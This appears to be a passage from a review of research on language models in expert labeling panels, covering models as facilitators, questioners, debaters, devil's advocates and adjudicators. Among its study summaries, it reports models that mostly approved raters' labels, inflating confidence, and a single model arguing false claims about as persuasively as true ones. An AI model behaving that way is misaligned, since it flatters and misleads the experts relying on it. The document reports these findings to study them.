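### A facilitator that waits for a reason to speak

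In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had the model decide when to intervene. They recruited 414 people online and put them in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job, which the instructions defined as the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. The candidates were rated on ten attributes. All three members saw the ratings for four of them, and each member also saw the ratings for two that the others didn't see.

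| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member's sheet favored a different candidate. Only member 1 started with a reason to choose A, the correct answer.

The facilitator had three kinds of message to choose from, each aimed at a common way for groups to fail. A summary lists the ratings that members have mentioned so far, in case they have lost track. A nudge invites a quiet member to contribute. A devil's-advocate message challenges a choice that the group is settling on too quickly. The system worked in a loop:

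1. Every ten seconds, it checked the chat for new messages from members.
2. If there was one, a first call to GPT-5 read the conversation and scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. The prompt set 80–100 as a strong need, 60–70 as a moderate one and 10–30 as counterproductive.
3. If the highest score was 70 or less, the facilitator stayed silent.
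4. If the score was above 70, a second call to GPT-5 wrote the winning message, in fewer than 75 words.
5. Before sending it, the system checked the chat again. If a member had written something in the meantime, it discarded the message and started over.

Suppose members 2 and 3 have quickly agreed on candidate C, and member 1 hasn't written anything for ten lines. The first call might give a summary 30 points, a devil's-advocate message 75 and a nudge 85, so the second call would write a friendly request to member 1. The prompt included an instruction to lower the score of any intervention that had just been used, which kept the model from sending the same person a nudge every ten seconds.

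In one condition, the whole group saw the facilitator's messages. In another, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. In the third, groups had no facilitator. Each condition had 46 groups.

After the discussion, members voted separately, and a group counted as correct only if all three voted for A. This happened in 15 groups (32.6%) without a facilitator, 26 (56.5%) with the shared facilitator and 26 (56.5%) with private ones. The gain of 24 percentage points is statistically significant, but with so few groups the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 44 points.

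The facilitator could influence the content of the discussion as well as its process. It didn't have the candidates' ratings or the correct answer, but the shared version's prompt listed which attributes each member held privately, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. A facilitator for a labeling panel would have no such list, because nobody knows in advance who has noticed what. The prompt for devil's-advocate messages also instructed the model to name a rival candidate and argue strongly for that person, which is a content intervention by the definition Alsobay's team uses. These messages reached 76% of participants with the shared facilitator and 56% of those with a private one. Because no condition limited the facilitator to a single kind of message, the trial can't show which kind helped.

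### More accurate, or just more often unanimous?

Facilitated groups were also much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, right or wrong. Córdova and colleagues report odds ratios of 4.11 for private facilitators and 4.75 for the shared one. With 46 groups in each condition, those ratios correspond to 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with the shared one. Subtracting the correct groups from each count gives the number that agreed on a wrong candidate.

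| Outcome | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Groups that agreed were about equally likely to be right with or without a facilitator, so most of the improvement came from having fewer split groups. Compared with no facilitator, the shared facilitator produced 11 more groups that were unanimous and right, and 4 more that were unanimous and wrong. That is better than chance, since a group that gave in to one member at random would have been right only a third of the time.

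It is unclear whether individual members became more accurate, because the paper doesn't report how many of them voted for A. This matters for labeling, where a majority is often enough. If two of the three members had chosen A in most of the 23 split groups, a majority vote would have picked the right candidate without any facilitator. Depending on how the split groups voted, the majority would have been right in 15 to 38 of the 46 unfacilitated groups and in 26 to 34 of the groups with the shared facilitator. The facilitator might therefore have improved the majority label a great deal or made it slightly worse.

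The result also looks different if an adjudicator reviews every split vote and is right in a share q of those cases. The expected number of correct labels is then 15 + 23q without a facilitator and 26 + 8q with the shared one. The two are equal when q is 11/15, or about 73%. Above that, the unfacilitated groups do better. At 90%, for example, they end up with about 36 correct labels, compared with about 33 for the facilitated groups. With the facilitator, the adjudicator has 15 fewer cases to review, but a few more errors go unreviewed because the vote was unanimous. These counts are too small to establish that facilitation creates unanimous errors, but a project that uses disagreement to decide what to review should check whether it does.

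Other results also hint that the groups improved partly by converging and not only by pooling what they knew. Members mentioned an average of 2.3 of the private ratings for A with the shared facilitator, against 1.7 without a facilitator. With private facilitators they mentioned 1.9, which isn't a significant increase over having no facilitator, yet accuracy rose by just as much as with the shared one. By the end, all three members had seen enough to identify A as the best candidate in 15 groups without a facilitator, 19 with the shared one and 12 with private ones. Córdova's team suggests that a private facilitator may help members accept evidence against their first choice, though this analysis was exploratory.

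### Why the two trials may have come out differently

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Starting preferences | All favor the same wrong option | Each favors a different option, one of them right |
| Time for discussion | Ten minutes exactly | At least five minutes |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the model speaks | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When an intervention scores above 70 |
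| Challenges to an early consensus | Not part of the role | Yes |
| Bonus for a correct answer | None | $1.50 each if all three are right |
| What counts as correct | A majority reports that the group chose the best city | All three members vote for the best candidate |
| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with a shared model facilitator | 23% | 57% |

Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has varied them one at a time, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 succeeded where GPT-4o failed.

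Starting preferences probably matter. When five people all favor Myloria, the facts they share have to overturn a consensus. In the trial with three candidates, the group starts divided, so members have to discuss the evidence anyway, and one of them already favors the right candidate. Córdova's team acknowledge that giving members the same wrong preference would make their task harder. The five clinicians have the easier position as long as D speaks up, but a panel that has unanimously missed the dose is more like the groups that preferred Myloria.

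The devil's advocate may also have helped. In an older experiment with human groups, *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, though with more personal friction. It adds that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more strongly hidden, so a devil's advocate might not have helped the groups that preferred Myloria.

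The two trials measured outcomes differently, so their results are less comparable than they look. In the city trial, each member reported in an exit survey which city the group had chosen. All the members gave the same answer in 254 of the 281 groups, as one would expect when people describe a decision they have just made together, so a facilitator had little room to raise that figure. In the candidate trial, members cast separate votes, half the unfacilitated groups split, and every split counted as a failure. A facilitator could therefore raise the score just by getting members to agree on the right candidate more often.

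Finally, the candidate trial had a clear rule for finding the right answer, which was to count the exceptional ratings. The best city was the best only if every fact carried equal weight, and a group could reasonably care more about transportation than about friendly residents. Labeling guidelines can include both kinds of question. "Is the dose above the maximum?" has a rule, while "would this answer hinder the patient's understanding?" leaves the weighing to the expert. A facilitator that lists what people have said is likely to help more with questions that have a rule.

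### Neutral facilitators can shift the result

A facilitator can influence a group's decision even if it never states an opinion. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a study of 879 members of the public, who discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. The task had no correct answer. Each person proposed a division, discussed it with the group for five minutes, then gave a final division alone.

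In the larger of their two experiments, with 225 groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized some discussions. It checked others for common problems on a list, such as agreement without reasons, and stepped in when one occurred. Neither approach significantly increased agreement compared with having no facilitator, although agreement was already so high that there was little room to improve. The money was divided somewhat differently, however. For example, one charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less when the model checked for problems and 3.8 points less when it summarized.

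One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the facilitators often repeated a division that one participant had proposed, which gave unusual proposals more prominence and perhaps more authority. Written summaries have roughly the opposite problem, since minority views tend to get lost in them. For the clinicians, repetition would be useful if it kept attention on the wrong dose, but harmful if it made E's complaint about tone a leading argument. The researchers had not planned the analysis of individual charities in advance, so the size of the shift is uncertain. A labeling project could still look for the same effect by comparing how often each label occurs with and without the facilitator.

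Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, and many said that it made everyone feel included. In the transcripts, however, turns were no more evenly divided among the three members than before, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. The summarizing facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the three people's combined 128. Parisi and colleagues warn against judging facilitators by how much people like them. This applies to expert panels too, since clinicians' enjoyment of a discussion is little evidence that they found the dose.

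Model facilitators can learn to talk less. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a model built its own list of facilitation rules from scratch, proposing changes after studying transcripts and participants' feedback from earlier discussions. A second model then compared what a facilitator would do under the new and old rules at the same points in a conversation, without being told which was which. In 462 live conversations among groups of three, a facilitator with the finished list spoke about 25% less often than facilitators with prompts written by the researchers, and participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking. The comparison participants took part in an earlier stage of the project, and the tasks measured agreement and participation, not accuracy. Still, the results suggest that groups don't need a facilitator to post every 90 seconds.

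### Questioning one rater at a time

Live discussions are hard to organize, even when the participants are strangers at their computers. Córdova's team had to exclude 48 of 186 groups, mostly because someone didn't cast a final vote. Getting five clinicians into the same chat is even harder. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the group discussion with a model that questions one rater at a time about that rater's own label.

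In the study, 133 members of the public each labeled two items. They decided whether a product review was sarcastic and whether a sentence expressed a particular relation between a person and a place. For example, does "Litvinenko died of radioactive poisoning, from Polonium 210, in his home in London" express that Litvinenko lived in London? After labeling both items, the raters discussed each one with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and could then change their label or switch to "not sure".

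The model used a form of Socratic questioning, in which one person tests another's claim by asking about it instead of arguing against it. The rater stated a label and pointed to the words that supported it. The model asked how those words supported the label and whether another reading was possible. If the answers revealed a gap in the reasoning, the rater revised the claim and the questions started again. If the reasoning held up, the model encouraged the rater to record the label. The prompt instructed the model to be respectful, keep its messages short and not use outside knowledge.

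With the Litvinenko sentence, the model might ask what counts as living somewhere, and whether the rater would still say yes if the sentence mentioned a hotel instead of a home. In one real conversation, a rater thought a review was sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The model asked whether a plainer title, "Didn't Like This At All", would change that, and the rater said it would. Answers to such questions show where a rater draws the line between two labels, which helps when revising the guidelines.

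### What the relation labels show

Khadar and colleagues compared their participants' accuracy with that of online workers who had discussed items with each other in real time, in an experiment that Schaekermann and colleagues published in 2018. Of the 40 relation items, 25 had a reference label, and the accuracy figures cover the 21 of those that the workers had discussed. Khadar's participants gave 71 labels to the 21 items, and their accuracy rose from 53.52% before the conversation to 64.79% after it. The workers' accuracy after their discussion was 48.86%.

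The gap between 64.79% and 48.86% is a poor measure of what questioning achieved. About six points of it existed before any discussion, since the workers in the earlier experiment started at 47.16%. During discussion, accuracy rose by 11 points with the model and by 2 points in the earlier experiment. With only 71 labels, the 11-point rise is a net gain of eight correct labels.

The two experiments also differed in when participants discussed items. In the earlier one, workers discussed an item only when they disagreed about it enough, so the comparison data include some individual labels that never went through a discussion. In the newer one, every rater had a conversation about every item. No group of raters reviewed their labels without the model, so some of the eight labels might have changed anyway.

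Part of the gain could also reflect a bias toward "not expressed" that happened to suit these items. The number of correct labels rose from 20 to 29 out of 45 on items where "not expressed" was the correct answer, but fell from 18 to 17 out of 26 on items where the relation was expressed. All of the improvement therefore came from raters switching to "not expressed". Khadar's team found that the model sometimes wrongly told raters that a relation counts only if the text states it outright, which pushes them toward that label. They report that the model corrected misunderstandings of the task more often than it caused them, but a set with more implied relations might still have produced a loss.

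There was no clear gain on sarcasm. The reviews had no reference labels, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy. Raters changed 6% of their sarcasm labels after talking to the model, compared with 11% in the earlier experiment, but the difference wasn't significant. Questioning probably won't settle whether a review is sarcastic if people use the word differently, but it can make each rater's reasons explicit, so that a project can tell a careless label from a considered one.

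Raters also became more confident, with the share of labels about which they were "very sure" rising from 58% to 85% across both tasks. Confidence rose much more than accuracy did on the relation items, possibly because the model's most common kind of message approved the rater's label. One participant called it an echo chamber. Others had the opposite experience. The model told one rater outright that "not expressed" would be the more accurate label, giving an opinion instead of asking a question. A project that weights experts' votes by their stated confidence should therefore use the confidence reported before the conversation.

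### Using a questioner on an expert panel

Questioning raters separately solves the scheduling problem, but it doesn't necessarily save expert time. Khadar's participants averaged 15.4 minutes labeling, discussing and relabeling two items, or nearly 8 minutes per item. At that pace, five clinicians would spend about 38 minutes in total on one answer, not far below the 50 minutes in the earlier live-discussion example. It would make sense to question raters only about disputed items, or only when they gave no reason for their label.

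Separate conversations also prevent a senior colleague from swaying the others. But if the same model runs every conversation, its tendencies can influence the whole panel. If it gives all five clinicians the instruction to count only explicitly stated errors, their labels will shift in the same direction, and five matching votes will be weaker evidence than they seem.

The bigger drawback is that nobody learns what the others know. The model can ask clinician A whether the answer might contain an error, but A may reread the text and still miss the problem with the dose, which D raised only in a separate conversation with the model. MicroTalk, an older labeling system that Khadar's team describe, partly addressed this by showing raters the reasoning of someone who had chosen a different label, without bringing the two together. The model could likewise tell A that a colleague considers the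 dose too high, leaving out the colleague's name and the current vote, and ask A to check the prescribing information. A's second label would no longer be independent of D's, so the project would need to keep A's first label as well.

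## Letting the model argue as a member of the panel

A model that argues as a panelist can tell clinician A that the dose is wrong, which a model that only asks questions can't do. It can write in the discussion: "The third sentence recommends twice the maximum dose for a child. The prescribing information gives the limit." The clinicians can check this in a minute, and all of them might change their labels as a result, whereas the model's vote alone could only force a tie.

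A wrong argument can also do more damage than a wrong vote. If the model generates a fluent but false argument that the limit doesn't apply to older children, clinician D may withdraw the one objection that mattered.

### How selective the persuasion has to be

Suppose a panel labels a share a of items correctly before the model joins in. The model's arguments then correct a share w of the panel's wrong labels and overturn a share c of its right ones. Accuracy changes by

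(1 − a) × w − a × c

If the panel starts at 90% accuracy, it has nine right labels for every wrong one. Arguments that fix 30% of the wrong labels and spoil 5% of the right ones would add 3 percentage points and remove 4.5, lowering accuracy to 88.5%. The same arguments would raise the accuracy of a group that starts at 50% by 12.5 points. Most of the experiments below involved lay people or models that started near 50%, where arguments can more easily help.

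### What people gain from reading a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied whether people can reach the truth by judging arguments from AI systems that know more than they do. The 507 participants, lay people recruited online, each chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or had only supported research into them. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example, that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

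In one experiment, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The number of people who chose the true statement rose from 38 (41.3%) before reading to 53 (57.6%) afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it.

Another 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which was true in some sessions and false in others. Their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Sixteen people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. The two experiments are hard to compare because the debate readers started lower and the final gap of nine points could be due to chance. But a single model seems to have been about as persuasive when arguing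 for false statements as for true ones. If that holds on a labeling panel, the value of a model's argument depends mainly on how often the model is right, and having a second model argue the other side would help.

The debate corrected 35% of the initially wrong answers (19 of 54) and overturned 11% of the initially right ones (4 of 38). By the formula above, those rates would lower the accuracy of any panel that starts above about 77%. Experts are probably harder to mislead in their own field, and four people are a small sample for estimating a rate. Still, a gain among people who started below chance is weak evidence of how the same debate would affect a good panel.

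### What the discussion added

In two further experiments, people read a debate and then discussed it. In one, groups of two to four people talked in a chat for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. In the other, each person joined a chat with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers had told to argue opposite sides.

Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups of three would have voted without any discussion. The table separates the effect of reading from the effect of talking.

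| Procedure | Right before the debate | Right after reading it | Right after discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 people, talking with each other | 51.97% | 62.99% | 62.20% |
| 105 people, each talking with two models | 50.48% | 54.29% | 57.14% |
| 72 groups of three, majority vote | 43.06% | 62.50% | – |
| The same groups, votes weighted by confidence | 45.83% | 65.28% | – |

Discussion among people made almost no difference to how many had the right answer, since seven people moved away from it and six moved to it. In the chats with two models, nine people moved to the right answer and six moved away from it, a net gain of three that could easily be chance. Average confidence still rose by about five points in both experiments.

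Weighted voting has the highest final score, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers calculated the votes from existing answers, combining sets of three people who had read the same debate, rather than having groups vote. Some of these people also appear in the rows on discussion. The weighted vote was right in 47 groups, only two more than the simple majority. The rise of nearly 20 points compares votes before and after reading, so it measures the effect of the debate, not of the voting. After reading, a majority vote of three people was no more accurate than the average person in the first row.

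These discussions also had little chance of helping. Everyone in a group had read the same debate and been told not to look anything up, so they had few new facts to offer each other. The two models repeated the debate format the person had just read, and each defended an assigned side, so a model's support for a position was no evidence that the position was true. On a labeling panel, by contrast, the model would argue for the label it had reached itself, and the clinicians could look up the prescribing information.

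The models' stated confidence also did not indicate whether their answers were correct. The researchers had given one model in each chat a mistaken belief about the general topic. Those models reported average confidence above 84 out of 100 at every stage, although they were right less than a third of the time.

### Conformity in panels of models

Carro and colleagues also ran panels made up entirely of models, which let them choose which models would start in the minority. Their instructions gave each model either a correct or a mistaken belief about the topic. Panels of three split 2–1 and panels of seven split 4–3, with the mistaken side in the majority half the time. After reading a debate, the models stated their main points, responded to each other and gave a final verdict.

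In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for members in the majority. The researchers had made mistaken majorities as common as correct ones, so being in the minority didn't make a member more likely to be wrong. In other settings, moving toward the majority is often sensible, because two independent judges who agree are more likely to be right than one who doesn't.

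The next table shows whether dissenters at least gave way more often when they were wrong.

| Panel | Dissenters who were right and gave up their answer | Dissenters who were wrong and adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three members from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven members from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

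When the panel members were copies of one model, dissenters who were right gave up their answer more often than dissenters who were wrong, though in panels of three the difference could be chance. In mixed panels, dissenters who were wrong gave up their answer more often, and for panels of seven this difference between mixed panels and copies is statistically significant. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.26% to 64.29%. The accuracy of panels of seven copies went from 50.94% to 48.09%, which isn't a significant change.

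The mixed panels used five models from three companies, but the researchers also gave the panel members different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Either way, the result is another reason, besides the lack of effective votes, not to fill several seats with the same model.

When the instructions required a consensus, dissenters changed their answer 53.8% of the time, about twice as often as without the requirement, and accuracy fell significantly, from 48.96% to 44.04%. About 4% of the panels (roughly 16 of 386) never agreed, and the researchers counted those as wrong. The whole decline amounts to 19 panels, so much of it may come from deadlocks rather than from panels that agreed on a wrong answer. In a labeling project, a deadlock is much less harmful than a wrong consensus because the item can still go to an adjudicator.

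These models were instructed to hold a belief and to revise it if they read strong enough reasons, so their switches are at best a rough guide to how experts change their minds. But human panelists can also give in to dominant members, as the sleep technologists did in their trial sessions. If a panel must reach agreement, a fluent model that repeats the majority's view could make it even harder for clinician D to keep disagreeing.

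### Models discussing expert labels

Models that argue for their own labels do better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three models discuss 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labeled. The expert labels served as the reference. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence about monetary policy points to tightening or easing, and identifying the function of a passage in a court decision.

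Each model first labeled the item alone and explained its reasoning. If the three labels didn't all match, each model read the others' labels and reasons and labeled the item again, for up to two rounds. Fewer than ten items were still in dispute after that, and a majority vote settled them.

Discussion raised accuracy on all five datasets and beat a majority vote on the models' first labels. Unlike the people who had all read the same debate, these models brought their own reasons to the discussion. They also came from at least two companies, which fits Carro and colleagues' finding that mixed panels did better.

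In principle, three models discussing their labels could get every item right on which at least one of them started with the right label, but they still fell short of that ceiling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but not reliably to the correct one. When one member rarely changes its label and the others change theirs more readily, the group tends to end up with the first member's label.

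Agreement also rose much further than accuracy would justify. After the last round, the models agreed almost perfectly on all five datasets, including the court decisions, where no model working alone had matched the experts on more than 48% of items. A project team that saw only the final labels might mistake that agreement for certainty.

*Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that panels of models slightly outperformed the average single model but not the best one, usually GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to change correct labels to match the other models' labels. On notes about hospital patients, discussion sometimes made the labels worse. The models in both versions are now old, and stronger ones would get more labels right before any discussion. But a project that knows which model is best for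 its task should test that model alone before paying for a discussion.

### The model as devil's advocate

People often play devil's advocate badly because they don't believe what they are saying, and some worry about annoying their colleagues. A model can take the role without that social risk. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested sometimes played devil's advocate, but an earlier experiment had a model do so for the whole discussion.

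In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) recruited 350 lay people online and formed 120 groups, most of them with three members. Each group judged whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a prediction from RiskComp, a conventional statistical model, discussed the case and voted. In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 acted as devil's advocate, challenging either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's prediction. In some of these conditions it made three short criticisms at the start, and in others it made its challenges throughout the discussion.

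The versions that took part throughout classified each message before replying:

1. Is the participant analyzing the case? If not, stay silent.
2. Does the participant side with the view that the model is supposed to challenge? If not, stay silent.
3. If so, question the participant's reasoning in one or two sentences.

Of the four versions, only the devil's advocate that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion improved accuracy significantly over having no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, and was barely significant (p = 0.047). Even if none of the four versions had any effect, at least one would reach that level by chance nearly a fifth of the time. Challenging the group's majority made no significant difference.

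The gain was also smallest for the defendants RiskComp most often got wrong. The researchers had trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with few prior crimes, and it was right on only 37.5% of them in the experiment, against 62.5% of the other defendants, who accounted for most of the gain. The devil's advocate knew what RiskComp had predicted but not how it was trained, so it had no specific reason to doubt the predictions for Black defendants with few prior crimes.

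In one chat log, the model pointed out that a defendant was a 21-year-old man and not a juvenile, the kind of correction a labeling panel would want. At other times, it repeated itself or asked about facts that weren't in the file, and people began to ignore it. Groups with the most successful version wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. They also had the highest accuracy, but their members felt least successful and rated their teammates' information as less useful, so satisfaction is a poor measure of a devil's advocate, just as it was for facilitators.

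There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. Later work has looked more at how dissenters feel. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said a model acting as devil's advocate made disagreeing less lonely. Participants described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and one doubted it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

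*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways of helping a low-status member who disagrees with the majority. The discussion broadened and the atmosphere improved when the model raised its own counterarguments, but participants often felt less safe and less satisfied when it paraphrased the dissenter's message and passed it on anonymously. A project that tells clinician A, without naming D, that "a colleague" considers the dose too high may have the same problem, because people on a panel of five can often guess who the colleague is.

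### Medical panels compared with a model afterwards

Doctors already use panels for decisions with no simple answer. A tumor board brings together surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists to recommend treatment for a cancer patient. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, usually see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. Both would suit a model that gives reasons, but most published studies compared a model's answers with decisions the experts had already made.

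*Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* used 25 simulated head and neck cancer cases. ChatGPT-4o's recommendation matched the tumor board's in 21 cases, and Llama 3's matched in 23. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* used real decisions and found that one model agreed substantially with the board, while another was more cautious and agreed less.

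*How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* describes a rerun of a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology, with models in place of the experts. Every model reached consensus on a larger share of the 180 questions than the human panel did. This is a doubtful advantage, since repeated runs of one model can agree simply because they come from the same model.

None of this shows what happens when a model joins the panel. If a model matches the board in 23 of 25 cases, its value as a member depends on the two where they disagree, and on whether the specialists would recognize a good argument.

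### Medical panels that read the model's reasons

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tried to build a model into the procedure. One phase again compared separate answers: six clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia and agreed in direction on 95% of them. In a later phase, two panels of six senior experts answered 143 questions about endurance training and 159 about strength and mixed training. Gemini answered them too, and the design allowed a facilitator to check material from the model and pass it to the panel. Gemini's answers diverged on only four of the strength-training questions, all of which required judgment about context.

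Speed and Metwally, who did the work at Google, credit the model with helping to resolve differences. But the study had no panel of senior experts working without Gemini, so it can't show how much the model contributed. One person also facilitated the panel, prompted the model, classified everyone's reasons and decided when an apparent disagreement was really agreement under different conditions.

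*A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* mentions another project in which models joined human experts as active panel members. Those panels could reach agreement faster, but not necessarily on the right answer.

The clearest example of experts reading a model's advice comes from a German hospital. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) followed a tumor board through 17 real cases. The board discussed each patient and made its decision as usual, then read and discussed recommendations from two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b. The models ran on an ordinary laptop so that patient data stayed in the hospital. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change a decision only if a recommendation revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

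The board changed one of its 17 recommendations, adding a follow-up examination after Gemma flagged a secondary finding on a scan that nobody had acted on. A model should help clinicians in this way, by pointing to something they missed in the file so that they can check it. With only 17 patients, the true rate of such changes could be from almost 0% to 29%. The study also didn't measure whether the change benefited the patient.

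The board members considered the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings for Gemma and 17% for gpt-oss, and thought it could improve the decision in 30% and 23%. Some recommendations did not account for earlier radiotherapy recorded in the patient's file, and one treated a biopsy as an incomplete removal of the tumor. Specialists who had just discussed the case could spot these mistakes, but tired raters on their fortieth item might not. Both models were far weaker than the best available in 2026, so a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

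The order the ethics committee required would also work well for labeling. If the clinicians record their labels before reading the model's argument, the project can see every label that the argument changed and have an adjudicator check those items. It can then estimate w and c for its own experts and stop showing them the arguments if the losses outweigh the gains.

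## Having the model propose the final label

If the clinicians still disagree after everyone has made their case, a senior colleague usually decides the label, but a project can give this job to a model instead. This role is more demanding than the others because the model labels only the items that experts disagreed on, and its label can replace the whole panel's judgment.

### The procedure

1. The project sends the model the item, the labeling guidelines and the conflicting labels, sometimes with the experts' reasons.
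2. The model returns one label and an explanation.
3. The project records that label as final, or shows it to an expert who can accept or change it.

Human adjudicators in medicine work in much the same way. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a senior hematologist settled disagreements between two annotators who had answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The hematologist saw both answers side by side, with the annotators' evidence and comments, and could adopt either or give a new one.

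A vote is more limited because it uses only the labels and can only choose among them. Suppose the form asks the five clinicians what kind of error the chatbot's answer contains. Two write "none", two write "tone" and D writes "dose". The vote is a tie between "none" and "tone", but an adjudicator who rereads the answer can side with D. The adjudicator can also combine labels ("dose and tone") or add one that nobody mentioned ("no allergy warning"). If the only options are "error" and "no error", the adjudicator can't add a label but can still give a new reason in the explanation.

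Some projects have a person check everything the model decides. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had two models tag the concerns raised in 257 research papers, and a third model settled disagreements by consulting the papers. The researchers then checked the tags on every paper by hand and looked for concerns the models had missed. This can catch errors that all three models share, but it saves much less time than checking only the disputed papers.

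### Copied, recombined and new labels

In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) examined where a model adjudicator's labels come from. The task was to mark opinions in reviews of laptops and restaurants. In the simpler version, each opinion has three parts: the thing discussed, the words that express the opinion, and whether the opinion is positive, negative or neutral. A remark that the lobster ravioli was very salty should be labeled (lobster ravioli, salty, negative). The harder version adds a category, such as food quality, and includes opinions that the reviewer only implies.

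Three models annotated each sentence. The model that had performed best on a small set of labeled examples then received the sentence and all three sets of annotations, and wrote the final set. The researchers compared this adjudicator with several voting rules that required support from at least two annotators. The strictest rule kept only opinions that two annotators had marked identically. Another grouped similar opinions and took a majority vote on each part, so it could combine one annotator's category with another's wording.

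The table shows the adjudicator's output with the researchers' largest models, which had roughly 30 billion parameters. An opinion counts as correct if it exactly matches one that human annotators marked.

| Source of the adjudicator's opinion | Simpler task | Correct | Harder task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an annotator | 2,643 (96%) | 62% | 1,133 (53%) | 40% |
| Recombined from several annotators | 17 (1%) | 12% | 291 (14%) | 17% |
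| Contains something no annotator proposed | 98 (4%) | 9% | 711 (33%) | 12% |

With the smallest models, 94% of the outputs on the simpler task were copies. The adjudicator therefore did little there that a vote couldn't do, and neither method was consistently better. With the largest models, the strictest vote scored highest on two of the four datasets and the adjudicator on the other two.

On the harder task, the adjudicator returned 585 correct opinions, compared with 394 for the best voting rule. The new material was mostly wrong, but it supplied 84 of the correct opinions. The other 501 copied or recombined what the annotators had proposed, so better use of their proposals accounted for more than half of the adjudicator's advantage.

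In one laptop review, for example, two annotators labeled praise for the battery life as portability and the third labeled it as battery quality. The voting rules that produced an answer gave portability, but the adjudicator chose battery quality, as the human annotators had. A panel would likewise want an adjudicator to side with clinician D when only D notices the dose.

On the harder task, 27% of the adjudicator's opinions were correct, or 35% if we exclude those that contained new material. A project could therefore send the new material to an expert and trust the copies somewhat more. But most of the copies were also wrong, so none of these labels would be safe to accept without review.

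Larger adjudicators didn't always perform better. In the middle size class, with about 14 billion parameters, the adjudicator did worse than the best single annotator on all four datasets for the simpler task. When Negi and colleagues replaced it with a model less than a third of its size that reasons at length before answering, scores rose on the datasets they reported.

These results may not carry over directly to an expert panel. The annotators were themselves models, which may disagree for different reasons than experts do. The adjudicator also processed every sentence, including those the annotators agreed on, so the percentages don't measure its accuracy on disputed items. It was the same model as the best annotator and may have favored its own earlier answers, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not have it relabel the sentences without the other annotations, so part of its gain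 may come from relabeling the sentences with a different prompt and new examples.

### Simulating the experts' consensus

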